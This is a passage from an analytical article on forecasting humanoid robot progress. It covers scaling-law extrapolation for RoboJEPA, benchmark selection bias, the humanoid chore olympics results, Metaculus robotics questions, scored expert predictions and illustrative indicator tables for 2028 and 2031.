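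This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, but choosing the winner by its score on the hidden points weakens the test, because those points can then no longer show how well the formula predicts new results. If four worthless formulas each had an independent 20% chance of landing close to the hidden points by luck, there would be a 59% chance that at least one did. The problem is probably small here, because there were only four candidates and the same one won on both sets of data. It would have been better to choose the formula by how well it predicted the two-billion-parameter models, then check it once on the larger models. The team could also publish a prediction for a model that nobody has trained yet.

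Accurate short-range predictions are weak evidence that a formula will hold in the long run. All four formulas came within about 3% of the larger models' actual error in the simulated kitchens, but their predictions diverge at larger scales. The lowest possible error in the kitchens is 0.075 under the power law and 0.171 under the winning formula. At a hundred times the largest run's compute, the power law predicts an error of about 0.14. The winning formula predicts 0.17, hardly better than the 0.18 it gives for the largest run. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation with their current data and training budget.

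That floor depended on how the models were trained. The fitted floor dropped when the team added sharper images and, in the last phase of training, had the models predict ten steps ahead instead of two. The new method also changed how well the robots could reach around an obstacle. Larger training runs clearly did better, whereas with the old method extra compute had brought only uneven gains and some smaller models had beaten larger ones. A forecast based on the first models would have been too pessimistic, even though the formula was sound for the method it described.

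Extrapolating success rates can fail more abruptly. In a simulated object-pushing task, no model succeeded with less than about 10²² operations of training compute, but models of every size that reached that level began to succeed. Extrapolating from results below that level would have predicted continued failure.

### Who picks the measure

People often build a benchmark for a skill they expect machines to acquire soon, so an average over benchmarks, like the one in METR's study of nine fields, may overstate how fast AI is improving in general. For example, in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson describes the household challenges as partly a prediction, and says he looked for things that robots couldn't do yet but would be able to do soon.

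Running shows how much the choice of task can matter. If robots' times over 100 metres kept falling as fast as they did between the 2025 and 2026 Beijing games, robots would cover the distance in less than two seconds by 2028, at about 200 kilometres an hour. The 2026 sprinters also braked poorly. The Straits Times' *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* describes them slamming into a thick mat behind the finish line. At the same games, humanoids struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, Fung (2026) proposes laundry as a better test. A track keeps its shape and the finish line is in a known place, while a shirt may be inside out with one sleeve trapped under a towel. Fung says no robot can yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket to ironing.

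Small differences between tasks can also reverse a ranking. Zholus and colleagues compared their largest RoboJEPA model with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on a real robot arm. In pick-and-place, π0.5 succeeded in 53% of attempts and RoboJEPA in 27%. In lifting an object, π0.5 succeeded in 0% and RoboJEPA in 50%. The team suspects that π0.5 did badly at lifting because its training recordings seldom used the word "lift". The two models also received their goals differently, one as text and the other as a photograph, so neither result shows which is better overall. A forecaster who tracked only one of these tasks would get a misleading picture of both models.

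One remedy is to fix a varied list of tasks and rate all of them again every year. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, made a good starting point for Epoch AI in February. They rated 14 tasks on a five-step scale:

| Rating in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production | Picking varied items in a warehouse, underwater inspection |
| Pilot | Food delivery, carrying a person through a large building |
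| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |

The task definitions make it hard for a robot to pass by practising a single demonstration. For example, a robot that assembles furniture must not have trained on the furniture model it builds, and it must take no more than four times as long as an average person. The closest attempt found was a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. The list is also biased, because it includes only tasks with enough demonstrations or deployments to judge.

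### Fifteen chores with rules

Tests are most convincing when someone outside the company sets them before anyone knows the result. In September 2025, Holson published 15 chores in five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. The robot had to work autonomously, be shown in an uncut video at normal speed, and finish within ten times as long as Holson had needed. The first robot to do a task won a medal, and a later robot could take the title by being at least 25% faster.

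Holson also guessed that a robot would get through a door with a round knob by December, and that a robot able to hang up a dress shirt was three to ten years away. Overall, Holson expected the first bronze medals within a month or two and the hardest tasks to take a year to 18 months.

IHMC Robotics completed the door task in mid-October, when it got a robot through in 18 seconds. Three and a half months after the challenge began, Physical Intelligence announced ten more successes with π0.6. Scientific American counts 11, presumably because it includes an orange that the robot peeled with a metal tool. The rules ban tools for that task, and Physical Intelligence didn't count it. Holson wrote afterwards that robots had finished nearly all the tasks about 15 months sooner than expected.

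Holson's forecast was too pessimistic. It's less clear how much we can learn from the result about useful robots, because a single good video is enough for a medal. Physical Intelligence's robots were slow and succeeded only 52% of the time. At that rate, a company that films four attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. To its credit, Physical Intelligence published its average success rate, which the rules didn't require. It also reported that the robots completed 72% of the steps on average, so many failures came partway through a job.

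In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange by hand, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It also took 25% less time than Physical Intelligence's robot to unlock a door and 30% less time to turn a sock inside out.

### The harder list

In January 2026, Holson set 15 new tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Robots have to catch a thrown egg, hammer in a nail, put a duvet cover on a comforter, turn to page 67 of a paperback they are holding, and get into a car and fasten the seat belt. Several tasks need speed or strength, which the first list hardly tested. Holson also dropped the ban on sped-up video, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to comply. Sped-up video makes it harder for viewers to check whether a robot met the time limit.

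More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any task on Holson's second list, whereas ten tasks on the first list were solved in three and a half months. The lists can't show whether progress slowed, because Holson made the second one harder on purpose.

An unclaimed medal also doesn't prove that robots can't do a task. By January, nobody had claimed the first list's silver medal for pushing through a self-closing door, although Physical Intelligence had won gold for the harder task of pulling one open. Making a bed is on the second list, and a Physical Intelligence robot had already made beds in homes it had never seen, though it often needed more than one try. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) reports that robots in an August contest at a Beijing hotel had 30 minutes to deliver luggage, restock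 the room and change the bed, and that judges gave half weight to robots under remote control. Neither bed-making effort was an entry in Holson's challenge, which also requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

The second list would be a better test if it had deadlines, but Holson gave none and admitted to being less confident about such guesses than before. Without deadlines, optimists and sceptics can go on disagreeing for as long as nobody has won a medal.

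### Small numbers and bigger budgets

Growth rates are unreliable when the starting number is tiny. If humanoid output doubled every six months from 2022 to reach 16,000 in 2025, it started at about 250. One order for 250 robots would have doubled output in 2022 but added less than 2% in 2025. A forecaster can check whether the small starting number distorts the growth rate by leaving out the earliest years and seeing if the doubling time stays the same.

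A second check is to separate the progress that came from higher spending from the progress that came from better methods. The largest RoboJEPA training run used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The team's curve therefore shows how error falls as a developer spends more, not how fast it will fall from one year to the next. Suppose a company's training budget doubles every six months, and better methods double what each dollar achieves every 12 months. The combined effect doubles every four months. Once investors stop increasing the budget, it doubles only every 12 months, even if methods keep improving at the same rate.

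One can measure a robot's efficiency by tracking how much data it needs to learn a fixed task at a fixed success rate. Physical Intelligence used 176 examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. About three and a half months later, Xingdong Era used 32% fewer examples. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* also highlights the smaller sample. If that pace continued, the data needed for this task would halve roughly every six and a half months, close to the long-run pace of METR's software trend. But these two results come from different companies with different robots, and they show a gain in efficiency only if both robots succeeded equally often.

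### Forecasters' records

When Epoch AI published its study of robot production in April 2026, it also released a set of forecasting questions with Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions. Metaculus lists ten questions in the series. The user who announced it, exmateriae, has posted eight robotics questions, which had the following estimates in early December 2026, among others:

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
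|---|---|---|
| When will general-purpose robots first build a small house without help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| Will an army deploy at least 5,000 robot dogs in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese companies ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |

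None of the eight questions has an answer yet, and few people have forecast on most of them. The estimate for the house is striking, since robot assembly of flat-pack furniture was still in early research in February. The $500 billion question measures spending, so a "yes" wouldn't show that robots had become more capable.

Once a question has an answer, a common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score:

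score = (p − x)²

A forecast's Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five.

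Forecasts can also change a lot before the outcome is known. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the forecast had risen to 74%. The question's wording makes it a weak test of ability, because several humanoids already cost less than $20,000 and a robot that learned only to copy simple gestures from video might qualify.

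Well-known people in robotics have also made predictions, but most are hard to score. Jensen Huang's "few years" has no end date, and he didn't define a general-purpose humanoid. Brooks gave a date, but people could disagree in 2036 about whether a robot hand is still "pathetic". Elon Musk was more specific. According to a Metaculus forecaster writing in September 2024, Musk planned to use humanoids inside Tesla by 2025 and mass-produce them for other companies from 2026. A single robot doing one simple task could count as "use", but mass production is easier to judge. In early 2026, Tesla was still saying that a production-ready robot was coming soon.

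Minas Liarokapis, who organized a humanoid contest in Greece, said that robots able to do dexterous work in homes are more than ten years away (Gulf Today, *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia*, 2025). Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, expected humanoids to enter homes in perhaps five to ten years (Robots and Startups, *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*).

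| Forecaster | Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | Humanoids at work inside Tesla by 2025 | Depends on what counts as use |
| Musk, 2024 | Mass production for other companies from 2026 | Very unlikely, with under four weeks left |
| Huang, March 2025 | General-purpose humanoids in a few years | No date to check |
| Holson, September 2025 | Hardest chores on the first list take 12 to 18 months | Mostly too pessimistic |
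| Liarokapis, September 2025 | Dexterous home robots more than ten years away | Open until 2035 |
| Brooks, January 2026 | Robot dexterity still "pathetic" beyond 2036 | Open until 2036 |
| Playter, early 2026 | Humanoids enter homes in five to ten years | Open until 2031–2036 |
| Gajewski, December 2026 | A robot assembles others like it in under two years | Open until late 2028 |

The table can't yet show which side forecasts better. Musk's prediction about production was too optimistic and Holson's was too pessimistic. The open forecasts also have different deadlines. If someone predicts that robots will do something by 2028, everyone will know by then whether they were right. A prediction that robots won't do something before 2036 can fail at any time, but nobody can confirm it until that year. In the meantime, sceptics will look right simply because their deadlines are later.

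### Four numbers to watch

A few measurements could separate the three views much sooner. The first is how long a robot works before a person has to step in. Companies often report the share of time a robot works on its own, which is harder to interpret. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot that worked on its own 92% of the time. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 38 minutes of human help, which could be one long repair or hundreds of brief corrections. One person could watch many robots in the first case and hardly any in the second.

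Results also depend on the task. Rivière and Denain report that a Dyna Robotics machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, although 0.6% of its attempts failed. By the rule of three, it probably averages more than eight hours between interventions, but napkins are all alike. A fair comparison over time needs the same mix of jobs, in places where the robot hasn't trained, and a count of every intervention, including remote ones. Customers could supply these figures. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer with order-packing robots, who says that each new model has worked faster and more reliably and has been less tiring for the staff who step in remotely.

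The second measurement is the amount of robot data needed to teach a robot a new chore to a fixed success rate. The third is the cost of having a robot do as much work as a person does in an hour. The last is the share of robots that customers buy for productive work, which Counterpoint put below 40% in the first half of 2026. This share could fall even while the number of robots doing useful work rose, if companies bought many more robots to collect data.

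The table at the end gives numbers for each view at the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. The numbers are illustrative because few proponents have committed to figures. In the first two rows, robots improve twofold every seven months if they follow software. If physical bottlenecks hold them back, the same improvement takes 20 months, as it did for Tesla's driving software, and may stop altogether at jobs that need touch. On the third view, it takes 20 months until the end of 2028 and seven months after that. The starting points are GEN-1's 20 minutes between failures when folding boxes and Physical Intelligence's eight hours of data for the sock.

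The costs start from the earlier example of a $120,000 warehouse robot. If robots improve as software does, they work as fast as people by 2028, and one supervisor watches 20 of them. By 2031, the robot, its repairs and its installation also cost half as much, and supervision costs almost nothing. With physical bottlenecks, only the robots' speed changes, reaching 60% of human speed by 2028 and 75% by 2031. On the third view, costs match the bottleneck case until 2028 and reach $35 by 2031. The shares in the last row are rough guesses.

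The time between interventions should distinguish the first view from the other two most clearly. If ten robots each worked a 40-hour week at the end of 2028, people would step in about 110 times if robots had improved as fast as software and about 520 times if they hadn't. Telling the second view from the third will take longer, because they predict almost the same results until 2028. The test after that is whether the doubling time gets shorter as more robots go to work.

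| Indicator | Latest figure | Robots follow software (2028; 2031) | Physical bottlenecks (2028; 2031) | Later start, then acceleration (2028; 2031) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working time between interventions | 20 minutes | 3.6 hours; 5 days | 46 minutes; 2.7 hours | 46 minutes; 27 hours |
| Robot data for a new chore | 8 hours | 45 minutes; 1 minute | 3.5 hours; 1 hour | 3.5 hours; 6 minutes |
| Cost of an hour of a person's work | $78 | $35; $17 | $65; $52 | $65; $35 |
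| Share bought for productive work | Under 40% | 70%; 90% | Under 40%; under 50% | 40%; 75% |
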